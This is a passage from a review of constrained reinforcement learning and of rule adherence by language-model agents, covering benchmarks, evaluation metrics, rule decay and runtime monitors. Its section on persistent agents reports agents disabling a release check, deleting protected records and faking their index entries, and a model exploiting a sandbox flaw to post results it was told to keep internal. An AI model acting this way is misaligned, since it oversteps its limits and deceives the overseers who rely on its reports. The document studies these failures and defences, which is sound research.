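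Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on a simulated car merging onto a motorway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise changed.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.8 | 119.5 |
| LILAC+ | 1.6 | 109.7 |

Fixed constraints account for most of the improvement. LILAC+ removed about two-thirds of the remaining violations but earned 8% less reward. Stricter fixed limits might have done the same, but the car kept a smaller average clearance with LILAC+ than with fixed constraints, which suggests that its caution was better timed.

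### Is change slow enough to predict?

LILAC+'s safety argument assumes that conditions change slowly enough for forecasts to remain useful and that the agent can identify the current conditions. The second assumption was easy to meet in the experiment because LILAC+ read the conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer them from its sensors and would detect changes late.

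The first part is a problem even with perfect sensors. LILAC+ forecasts by counting how often one set of conditions has followed another, and it is biased towards predicting no change. Before a sudden, unfamiliar change, it therefore predicts that conditions will stay the same. With no change forecast, ρ is zero and this part of the method does not tighten the limit. Forecasting helps with rush hour, which comes every day, but not with a lorry that sheds its load. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that abrupt changes outside the forecaster's experience can make the method fail.

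Without a forecast, an agent can prepare for a sudden change only by being cautious all the time. To be sure of staying within budget on the first day of an unannounced festival, the courier would have to go fast no more than one time in five on every ordinary day, which would reduce earnings from 8 to 6.8 per trip.

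## How is adherence measured, and how do current methods score?

Most papers on constrained agents report the final policy's average cost, which does not show individual high-cost episodes or violations during training. Researchers have several other measures for these.

### What an evaluation can report

To test an agent, researchers stop training it, run it for many episodes and record each episode's total cost. From these totals they can calculate the average cost, the share of episodes over budget, the average excess in those episodes, and the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. The table gives all four measures for three couriers with a budget of 2.

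| Courier | Average cost | Trips over budget | Average excess on those trips | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 1 | 0% | – | 1 |
| Fast one trip in ten | 1.3 | 10% | 2 | 4 |
| Fast one trip in three | 2 | 33% | 2 | 4 |

Agents that pass a test of average cost can still differ in how often they exceed a budget in individual episodes. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) compares three agents with similar average reward on a task with a budget of one violation per episode. The agent trained to keep to the budget in each episode exceeded it in 0.4% of about 2,400 episodes, compared with 1.3% for the agent trained with a Lagrange multiplier and 13.8% for the agent trained with a fixed penalty.

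The measures can also move in opposite directions. When Kwon and colleagues gave their simulated ant an adjustable multiplier, the share of episodes over budget fell but the average cost rose. Both changes were larger than the random choice of test tasks would explain.

None of these figures shows whether violations are isolated or come in long runs. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes a measure that does. It divides the longest run of costly steps in each episode by the episode's length, takes the highest value in each batch of training episodes, and averages over batches. In the paper's example, two episodes have similar total costs, but their longest runs are 8 and 3 steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker argue that long violations do more harm, while brief ones teach the agent where the boundary is. That is reasonable for speeding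 or overheating, but less so for a collision, which can do all its damage in one step.

### Adding up violations during training

Ray and colleagues measure safety during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps. With a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode, an agent whose average cost equals the budget has a cost rate of 0.025. They count all costs, including those within the budget, because every unsafe event carries a risk. They acknowledge that an agent whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

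Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, count only the excess:

violation score = (1/d) × average over training of max(0, C(t) − d),

where C(t) is the average episode cost at point t in training. Suppose the budget is 25 and an agent's cost is 50 for the first fifth of training and 20 afterwards. The excess is 25 for a fifth of the time and zero for the rest, an average of 5, so the score is 5/25 = 0.2. The final policy passes with a cost of 20. The average cost over all of training is 26, so by the cost rate the agent was only 4% over budget.

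Like signed and cancellation-free violation, the two measures disagree more sharply about the courier that repeats the routes fast, slow, slow. Its cost rate is on budget, but its violation score is 0.33 if C(t) is the cost of each trip and zero if C(t) is the average over each group of three trips. CRAX has one data point for every million steps, or about a thousand episodes of 1,000 steps, so its score can also miss short swings.

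### From Safety Gym to CRAX

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 18 constrained environments in which three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged machine) each perform three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) at two densities of hazards. The layout changes at random in every episode. Safety Gym counts the steps that involve an unsafe interaction, so a limit of 25 allows them in 2.5% of an episode's 1,000 steps. OpenAI suggested that governments might one day use such measurements in safety standards.

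Ray and colleagues scored each method relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. On average across the 18 environments, PPO-Lag finished with 24% of PPO's reward and 2.6% of its excess cost, while CPO finished with 78% of the reward and 59% of the excess cost. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lag stayed close to its budget but earned almost no reward, although PPO learned to control the same robot well.

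*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added more robots, camera images, multi-agent tasks and running tasks with speed limits, along with a library of 16 algorithms. On the speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lag's cost was 98% lower than PPO's, and its reward was 45% lower. Costs oscillated more on the navigation tasks, where layouts are random. Ji and colleagues state that every constrained algorithm stayed within the cost limit on the speed-limit tasks, but their table shows exceptions, including one method whose average cost with the humanoid was 2.4 times the limit.

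Their comparison of different implementations of the same algorithm is a reason to be cautious about any ranking. On one goal-reaching task, PPO-Lag's cost was 1.5 times the budget in their library and 0.77 times in OpenAI's earlier code. On a button-pressing task, FOCOPS's cost was 1.2 times the budget in their version and six times in the original.

Safety-Gymnasium runs most of its simulations on ordinary processors, which limits how many training runs researchers can do. CRAX, released in June 2026, runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. On the three tasks Tomilin and colleagues compared, its top speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor, and they estimate it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

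### How the methods score on CRAX

CRAX has eight tasks. In three of them, a point robot reaches goals, moves in a circle or pushes a block. In two, a humanoid runs under a speed limit or moves forward under a low ceiling. In the other three, a six-legged robot walks with some of its feet raised, a two-legged robot avoids stepping in hazards, and a robot arm reaches for a target. Each task has three levels of difficulty, which makes 24 settings.

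Tomilin and colleagues trained plain PPO and seven methods that take cost into account. They trained each method for 500 million steps with each of ten random seeds (numbers that determine a run's chance events), then tested each final policy for 128 episodes. A method counted as safe in a setting if its average cost was below 25, and the best method was the safe one with the highest reward. The last column of the table, calculated from their detailed results, allows a cost of up to 27.

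| Method | Settings where best | Settings where safe | With cost up to 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 2 | 96% | 100% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 96% |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 88% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 88% |
| PPO-Cost (fixed penalty) | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Sauté | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| PPO (ignores cost) | 2 | 12% | 12% |

PPO-Lag was the safest method but often earned little reward. On the hardest goal-reaching level, its reward was 7, compared with 56 for P3O, which was also within budget. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced PPO-Lag's reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

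PPO-Cost subtracts cost from reward with a fixed weight of 1. It was safe on 88% of tasks at the easiest level but on only 25% at the hardest, which supports the argument that no one can choose the right penalty in advance.

Ranking best in a setting is sometimes weak evidence that a method works well. On the hardest six-legged task, P3O ranked best with a reward of 0.1, while PPO earned 15.6 by ignoring the constraint. PPO ranked best in two settings, but in both, even an agent that ignores cost stays within budget. In *SB-TRPO*, only methods with positive reward can have the best safety score, which rules out some useless agents but not one that barely moves.

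### Near misses and default settings

The cost limit is exactly 25, so a cost of 25.1 counts as a failure just as much as the 244 that Sauté reached on the easiest block-pushing level. On the easiest goal-reaching level, FOCOPS earned the highest reward but failed with a cost of 25.1, so PPO-Lag ranked best with a cost of 24.9. PPO-PID's failures were all near misses, with costs between 25.2 and 26.5, while none of Sauté's were.

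Chance can decide such cases. Multiplier methods steer the average cost towards the budget itself, so its true value may be almost exactly 25, and the test can only estimate it. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 40, an average over 128 episodes would typically be off by about 3.5. Averaging over ten policies with 128 episodes each would reduce the typical error to about 1.1, ignoring differences between the policies.

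The ranking also depends on settings unrelated to safety. Most of the methods share a PPO setting that limits how much one update can change an action's probability. The main comparison set this limit to 0.3. Lowering it to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lag, PPO-PID and P3O on the easiest block-pushing level to about 81, up from between 25 and 34. FOCOPS, which was best on that level in the main comparison, earned about 50 in the same experiment. Costs stayed close to 25.

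Sauté was the most sensitive to its settings. On three tasks, raising the discount factor for its remaining budget from 0.95 to 0.999 lowered its cost from between 84 and 102 to 11 or less, but also removed most or all of its reward. Its poor safety score is therefore partly due to the chosen settings, although no setting tested made it both safe and competitive on the two navigation tasks.

### The fastest learner violated most

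Tomilin and colleagues calculated the violation score for four methods on the easiest level of each task. They also measured learning speed as the average reward over training divided by the best final reward of any constrained method. P3O learned fastest, averaging 0.59, against 0.51 for PPO-Lag and 0.48 for PPO-PID.

P3O also had the highest violation score on every task where agents went over budget, except the circling task. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, its score was above 1, which means its average excess during training was larger than the budget itself, but its final policy passed with a cost of 19.3.

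PPO-PID violated constraints less than PPO-Lag on every task where either went over budget, as its designers intended. Their final costs were similar, so testing only the final policies would not have shown this advantage.

Training in stages gave mixed results. On the hardest arm-reaching level, agents that trained first without regard to cost and then with a constrained method finished over the cost budget with every method except FOCOPS. Starting on easier levels helped every method on that level except PPO-PID. Neither approach improved on direct training in the goal-reaching task.

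### How many training runs does a fair comparison need?

Two runs of the same method can produce very different policies because chance affects the network's starting weights and the experience the agent collects. To measure this variation, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on the easiest level of each task. They calculated how far the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the average score, as a share of that average.

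| Training runs | Margin on either side of the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

With three runs and an average reward of 50, the interval extends from 30 to 70. Adding runs beyond five narrows it only slowly. At ten runs, the margin was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

A narrow interval from a few runs can also be misleading. On the arm-reaching and block-pushing tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to give similar results. Ray and colleagues' original scores and most of Tetteh and Fleming's tail results come from three runs, so small differences between methods in those studies are weak evidence.

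Even CRAX's own results vary between experiments. With the same listed settings and training length, P3O's average reward on the easiest arm-reaching level was 98.6 over ten runs in the main comparison and 31.4 over three runs in a separate experiment on settings. Chance may not fully explain the difference, because the other constrained methods tested in both experiments also scored lower in the second.

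More test episodes can't replace more training runs. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compares PPO-Lag with a version that also uses signals from a vision-language model, with six runs of each and 200 test episodes per run. The average cost was 36.1 for PPO-Lag and 34.7 for the new version, but the new version was better in only four of the six pairs. Another 10,000 episodes per policy would measure those 12 policies more precisely, but wouldn't show whether the new version would be better in a seventh pair.

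### Learning from images

In the main CRAX comparison, agents receive numbers that include their own motion and, on the navigation tasks, the distances to nearby hazards. Because real robots often have to work from camera images, Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPO-Lag, P3O and FOCOPS on 64 × 64 pixel images from either a camera on the robot or an external one pointed at it.

On five of the eight tasks, neither the constrained methods nor unconstrained PPO learned anything useful from images. On the other three, all four methods earned less reward from the robot's own camera than from the list of numbers, and less still from the outside camera. None learned to push the block using the outside camera. The constrained methods also had more trouble staying within budget with images, especially those from the outside camera.

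Each agent saw only one frame at a time, and a single frame can't show how fast something is moving. This may account for part of the drop, but the experiment can't separate it from the general difficulty of learning to recognise hazards. The experiment also used only the easiest level.

### What a good score leaves open

CRAX's "safe" label averages cost over episodes and over training runs. If nine of a method's ten policies have a cost of 10 per episode and the tenth has a cost of 150, the average is 24, which is under the budget of 25, so the method is labeled safe. Someone who trains it once still has a one in ten chance of getting a policy whose cost is six times the budget.

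*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter test. It counts an episode as safe only if every state in it meets every constraint. It runs ten policies per method for 1,000 episodes each and reports the largest violation and the safety rate of the worst policy. The number of episodes matters because rare failures are easy to miss. If a policy completes 128 independent episodes without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 such episodes, the upper limit is 0.03%.

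Even a 0.03% chance of a violation per episode may be too high for a robot that works all day. CRAX episodes in the eight tasks last 200 to 2,000 steps, or 4 to 30 seconds of simulated time. An eight-hour shift is as long as 960 episodes of 30 seconds. If each episode's chance of a violation were independent, about one shift in four would include at least one violation.

A long shift also differs from a series of short episodes because nobody resets the robot every 30 seconds. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a failure can damage an object or leave a robot unable to continue its original plan. They treat sustained performance as a separate thing to test. In CRAX, an episode ends when the humanoid falls, and the speed-limit task doesn't count the fall as a violation, so a humanoid that falls over immediately is scored as safe.

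Simulators also contain only the hazards people put in them. Safety Gym's random layouts prevent an agent from memorising a route, but training and test layouts come from the same distribution, so the test has no new kinds of danger. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't fully cover the constraints that matter when people and machines work together, and that its results may not carry over to complex real applications.

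Simulators can miss failures even in familiar events. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that control smart homes and repeated matched scenarios on real devices. One simulator passed all 240 trials with lights, but a camera recorded 42 physical failures that each lasted less than a second. Checks of the final state missed them because the lights had settled by then. Cross-checking with a second simulator did not help, because it agreed with the first in every case that both covered.

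## Do agents built on language models keep to constraints through long tasks?

An agent built on a language model acts by writing text. It reads an instruction, writes a command, such as one to search an inbox, reads the result and continues, often for tens or hundreds of turns. Its constraint is usually a sentence in the text it reads, such as "ask me before you delete any email". The agents in earlier sections received a cost signal when they broke a limit, at least during training, but a language model agent that deletes an email without asking sees only a message that the deletion succeeded.

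In CMDP terms, nobody has written down the cost function, and the agent has to infer from the wording of the rules which actions have a cost. Most of these rules also allow no violations, so they are closer to an almost-sure limit with a budget of zero than to a limit on average cost.

### A Lagrange multiplier without a critic

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task several times, and the algorithm scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. GRPO does not need a critic because it compares the attempts with each other.

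To add a constraint, one can subtract λ times the cost and adjust the Lagrange multiplier λ as usual. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) argues for standardising reward and cost separately within the group and combining them afterwards:

advantage = (r − average r)/(spread of r) − λ (c − average c)/(spread of c),

where r and c are an attempt's reward and cost, and "spread" is the standard deviation.

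The courier example shows why it matters whether the algorithm standardises before or after subtracting the cost. In a group of two fast and two slow trips, a fast trip has a standardised reward of 1 and a standardised cost of 1, so its advantage is 1 − λ. The push towards the fast route shrinks to zero as λ approaches 1, then gradually reverses. If the algorithm subtracted the cost first and standardised the result, a fast trip would score +1 at any λ below 4/3 and −1 at any λ above it, so a tiny change in λ near 4/3 could reverse the update at full strength. Standardising separately also keeps the reversal point at λ = 1 whatever the scale of the rewards, whereas the reversal point depends on that scale when the cost is subtracted first.

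If every attempt in a group has the same cost, the method standardises those costs to zero, so training on that group does nothing to lower cost even if every attempt was far over budget.

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses this approach for a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The cost comes from touching obstacles. To avoid real collisions, the robot practises inside a video model that predicts what its camera would show. One network detects whether the predicted frames show success, and another estimates the chance of contact at each step. An attempt's cost is the average of its 16 highest contact estimates, and the budget is 0.2.

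In simulation, the trained robot completed its task without a collision in 53.25% of episodes, compared with 45.00% for the best competing method and 39.00% for the model before reinforcement learning. With obstacles in places that training had not covered, it did barely better than the best competitor (49.62% against 49.50%). On the longest tasks, which took about 470 steps instead of 170 to 230, the safe success rate was 34% both before and after training, even with familiar obstacle positions. This may be partly because errors in the predicted video can accumulate over a long task.

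Results also depended on the multiplier's starting value. On one task, starting it at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.6 gave safe success rates of 38%, 58% and 26%, respectively. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, each of which changed the multiplier by 0.05 times the excess cost. That left little time to correct a poor starting value, so the designer still had to guess a good one. The average predicted cost of 0.101 was well within the budget, but that figure is a network's estimate, and about one in six successful episodes in the main test still included a collision.

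### Judging whole attempts instead of measuring cost

It is often unclear how to score a violation by an agent that handles files and email, whereas a simulator can measure a robot arm's contacts. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) use a second language model as a judge. The agent attempts each task four times, and the judge compares all six pairs of attempts. The safer and more appropriate attempt in each pair gets 1 point, or both get half a point if they tie. An attempt's total, from 0 to 3, is the main part of its reward. The judge reads every tool call, so it can mark down an attempt for a dangerous step even if the attempt ends well. The agent can also write out a safety check before acting, and can refuse a task.

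The judge compares attempts in pairs to rank them. If it only marked each one as appropriate or inappropriate, all four would often get the same label, and GRPO would get no training signal from the group. But the ranking sets no limit on violations, so the least bad attempt still earns the highest reward even if all four break a rule.

Pairwise training of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, halved its score on a test of harmful tasks from 0.18 to 0.09 and raised its refusals of those tasks from 74% to 87%. Training with simple labels gave a harm score of 0.14, but the difference between the two methods may be chance, since six repeats of the pairwise training gave scores from 0.03 to 0.15. There is better evidence that pairwise training is the stronger defense against instructions that an attacker hides in tool results. These attacks succeeded 33% of the time after pairwise training and 44% after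 training with labels.

Training made another model, Phi-4, less safe. Its refusals of harmful tasks fell from 94% to 88%, while its refusals of harmless tasks fell from 43% to 19%. When a reward combines safety with appropriateness, training can improve one while worsening the other. A separate constraint would prevent this if it held.

### Rewards for staying within a stated budget

Some limits on software agents are easy to count, such as the number of steps, tool calls or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3.5 models to solve tasks within whatever budget the prompt stated. The agent read its remaining budget at every turn, much as Sauté RL adds the remaining budget to the state.

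Before this training, the larger model solved only 37% of tasks within a 36-step budget, and the smaller one 19%, even though both were told the budget. Lamb and colleagues then compared ten rewards that depend on the budget. The five in the table all give 1 for success within budget and 0 for failure within budget, but differ in how they treat runs that exceed it. The last column shows how many percentage points each method's success rate within budget falls below that of the best method at each budget, averaged across budgets.

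| Reward | What happens over budget | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | Subtracts a learned price plus a penalty for the size of the overspend | 2.92 |
| Gate | The attempt earns 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | The attempt earns −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | Subtracts a learned price only | 7.46 |
| Trunc | The attempt stops at the budget | 7.56 |

Gate-Neg generally kept agents within budget most often, but agents trained with it solved fewer tasks. The difference in expected reward may explain this. Suppose an agent near its limit will succeed within budget with probability p if it continues, and will otherwise overspend. Stopping earns 0 under both Gate and Gate-Neg. Continuing earns p on average under Gate, so it is better than stopping whenever success is possible. Under Gate-Neg, overspending earns −1, so continuing earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average and is better than stopping only if success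 is more likely than not.

Gate did better than Trunc, although neither gives any reward for success after the limit. With Gate, training includes what the agent does after passing the limit, so the algorithm can discourage those actions too, but practice attempts take longer.

Dual and Rate learn a separate spending penalty for each training budget, so an agent cannot make up for exceeding tight budgets by underspending on generous ones.

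Three of the trained agents adapted to their step budgets. They made about 1.9 tool calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. An agent trained only on task success made about one call per step whatever its budget. The better rewards also helped with budgets outside the training set and on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks, though none produced perfect compliance. Each comparison used one random seed, so the small gaps between Dual and Gate are weak evidence of a real difference.

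### Do prohibitions fade as a conversation grows?

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tests how well models keep to ordinary written rules, which have no counter showing how much of a budget is left. The study ran 4,416 trials with 12 models. In each trial, the model helped to investigate a fault in a web application. At turn 2 it read a policy with eight rules. Three required something in every reply, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. The user kept asking the model to investigate, then requested a detailed report at some turn between 5 and 25. Simple text searches checked the report against all eight rules.

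In ordinary conversations, the model Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. Every report included the required incident number, so an operator who checked only for that number would have missed the decline.

The contrast between prohibitions and requirements is less clear in the rest of the data. Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, to 53% by turn 25, but its compliance with the other three prohibitions stayed at 87% or above. Qwen 3.5 increasingly used bullet points, but it also left out a required closing phrase in more than half of its reports at every depth. Gemma 4 31B never broke a rule in 178 ordinary trials. Gamage recorded compliance rule by rule for only these three models and one other, Nemotron, whose results were erratic.

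For all 12 models, the next table gives the share of ordinary trials in which the report broke at least one rule.

| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 27% | 83% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 23% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 47% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 67% | 97% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% |
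| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87% |
| Nemotron 120B | 90% | 40% |

Violations became more common in seven models, less common in three and stayed the same in two. Most of these figures come from 30 trials, so differences of ten points mean little. Many of the models were old when Gamage tested them in spring 2026.

The amount of text in the conversation predicted failure, and the number of turns added almost nothing to the prediction. In ordinary use the two grow together, so this result depends on the trials that Gamage lengthened with extra tool descriptions. If it holds generally, an agent is more likely to break a rule after 10 turns with long log files than after 25 short exchanges.

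Gamage's explanation is that the model pays less attention to the policy as other text accumulates, although the experiment did not measure attention. The model may also be copying its earlier replies. If it has written the incident number in ten replies, it has ten examples to imitate. Replies that obey a ban on bullet points provide no such example, and any bullet point the model does write becomes an example of breaking the ban.

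All eight rules concerned format or wording, and Gamage chose them to avoid overlap with safety training. A rule against revealing passwords has the same grammatical form, but developers also train models to protect secrets. Models may therefore follow it for longer, though Gamage did not test this.

### Safety rules that lapse when a task resumes

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests safety more directly. In its benchmark, SCARBench, a user gives an agent a task with a safety rule, such as getting approval before deleting any email. The two then discuss other things before the user asks the agent to resume the task. The rule still applies, and nobody tries to trick the agent. The 103 scenarios cover email, files, finance, calendars and devices, network requests, and running scripts. Each has four versions, with a short or long gap and with or without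 a reminder of the rule, making 412 in total.

The table shows how often the agent finished the task but broke the rule.

| Model | Short gap, no reminder | Long gap, reminder | Long gap, no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
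| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

Neither a long gap nor a missing reminder alone made GPT-5.5 less safe, but together they raised unsafe completions about twelvefold. The long gap was only about 6,000 tokens, so the rule was still well within the model's context window. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), another benchmark, makes the same distinction for conversations without tools, where being able to retrieve an earlier instruction is necessary but not sufficient for following it.

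Greater capability did not solve the problem in this test. Among the five larger models, GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks safely when it had a reminder after a long gap, but it also had the most unsafe completions without one. It is the newest OpenAI model in the test, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones, so these rates may not describe current agents. Even a small risk of unsafe completion adds up for an agent that resumes tasks every day.

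### When finishing the task means breaking a rule

In SCARBench, an agent that remembers the rule can obey it and still finish its task. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, studied three tasks where the agent cannot do both. In one, it must shrink a store of records below a size limit, but deleting every record it is allowed to delete does not free enough space, because the rest are under a legal hold. To finish the other two, the agent would have to release software without the necessary approval, or send a partner a list that includes customers whose data it may not share. A policy that keeps the rules always exists, because the agent can stop and report the problem, but no such policy finishes the task.

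Developers make agents persistent because this helps on long tasks. Lee and colleagues did this through prompting. They told the agent not to leave the task unfinished and sent up to six further messages whenever it tried to stop. Across four models, the share of runs with violations rose from 29.2% to 58.3%.

They then kept the added persistence and simulated a user who replied each time the agent completed a step of its plan or tried to stop. The replies contained no information about the task or the rule.

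| Condition | Three open-weight models | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| No added persistence, no user | 38.9% | 0% |
| Added persistence, no user | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Silent user | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| User says to continue | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| User expresses trust | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| User asks why | 41.7% | 2.1% |

When the user asked whether the agent was confident in its last action, and why, the rate across all four models returned to 31.8%, close to where it started. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, broke rules much more often when the user expressed trust. For GPT-5.6-luna, the only commercial model, any reply that told it to carry on already removed most of the effect, though its figures are rough because each condition had 48 runs. All four versions with a user also paused the agent for approval before its first change, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing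 any of them with no user.

Many violations were elaborate. Some agents switched off the check that blocked the software release. Another deleted protected records and then recreated their index entries with invented details, so that the records still seemed to exist.

Persistence helped on other tasks, raising the share of runs with a valid solution from 60% to 79% on a set of hard optimisation problems. Most of the gain in quality came within the first four extra messages, so the agents may not have needed all six. Questioning did not lower performance on these problems, but few people will question an agent at every step of a long job, because they delegate the job partly to avoid that work.

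A less demanding substitute for a user's questions is to have the agent keep notes on what it is doing and what each decision relies on. In three of the models, keeping notes with no user present lowered violations from 51.4% to 35.4%, compared with 25.0% when a user asked questions. Notes worked as well as questions for GPT-5.6-luna, but gpt-oss-20b wrote them in every run and broke the rules just as often as without them.

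These tasks force a choice between the goal and the rule, so the rates give little evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. But the conflict does arise in practice. Lee and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that was told to post its results only to an internal channel, while the benchmark's documentation called for a public submission. The model found a flaw in its sandbox and made the submission. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, then added tests, monitoring of whole runs and more user control before restoring limited access.

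### Restating the rule at the right moment

In SCARBench, GPT-5.5's unsafe completions fell from 12.4% to 1.0% when the user repeated the rule on resuming the task after a long gap. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every few turns, before compliance drops, but does not report testing this.

A user may not remember which rule applies to a task, so Shen and colleagues built STAR-Guard to supply it automatically. When the user states a safety rule, a language model stores it outside the conversation, along with the kind of task it covers and the actions that trigger it. When a later task matches, STAR-Guard adds the rule to the current request. A second layer checks each action before it runs. If the rule requires confirmation first, this layer obtains it or blocks the action.

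The next table compares remedies for Qwen3.5-4B after a long gap.

| Remedy | Finished safely | Finished unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| General reminder | 50.5% | 28.0% |
| Keyword search of the conversation | 57.5% | 16.5% |
| Restoring the stored rule | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| Checking each action | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| STAR-Guard, with both layers | 81.2% | 1.9% |

A general reminder barely helped, so the agent needs to see the specific rule. Restoring that rule also helped the agent finish more tasks safely, which means the improvement did not come only from blocking actions.

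With STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or about 3% if repeats of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. The checks also work only if a language model has stored the rule correctly and matched it to the right task. Shen and colleagues designed both the system and the benchmark. Rules in real conversations may also be vaguer than those in the 103 scenarios.

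### Monitors that look a few steps ahead

Many workplace rules concern the order of events, such as "do not ship the product until payment is confirmed". The two events can be thousands of steps apart, which makes such rules hard to check by reading a log. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) tested whether language models could tell if a log showed one event eventually followed by another. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart, and did little better than guessing at longer distances. The strongest models handled this pattern, but they also got worse with distance when the pattern was more complex.

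An alternative, TRAC, splits the work between a language model and a conventional program. The language model only labels what happened at each step, for example "payment confirmed". The program stores the rule as a logical formula and rewrites it after every step to show what remains to be satisfied. Once payment is confirmed, the program can drop the rule against shipping before payment. Until then the formula stays the same, whether 3 or 3,000 steps have passed. TRAC with small models supplying the labels detected violations better than the largest models did when judging the whole log on their own.

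To prevent violations, an extended version samples several ways the agent might continue over the next three steps and counts how many would break a rule. If the predicted risk is too high, it can intervene in one of three ways:

- It can draw five possible actions from the agent and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It can add the unsatisfied part of the rule to the prompt.
- It can take the next action from a copy of the model that has instructions only to obey the rules.

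Alamdari and colleagues tested these interventions on planning deliveries, cooking and science experiments in simulated worlds, with 40 runs per method. For every combination of model and world, at least one intervention lowered the violation rate, and the agents earned about as much reward as before. No intervention was best everywhere. The researchers deliberately avoided the strongest available agents, which broke the rules too rarely to show a difference.

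Sampling can miss rare violations. If a violation has a 5% chance of occurring within three steps, ten sampled continuations will all look safe about 60% of the time. A monitor also can't predict violations of a rule such as "every invoice must eventually be paid", because no delay, however long, breaks it. An operator has to add a deadline before the monitor can enforce the rule.

Three steps are enough to stop an agent that is about to ship an unpaid order, but far too few for the courier at the junction.
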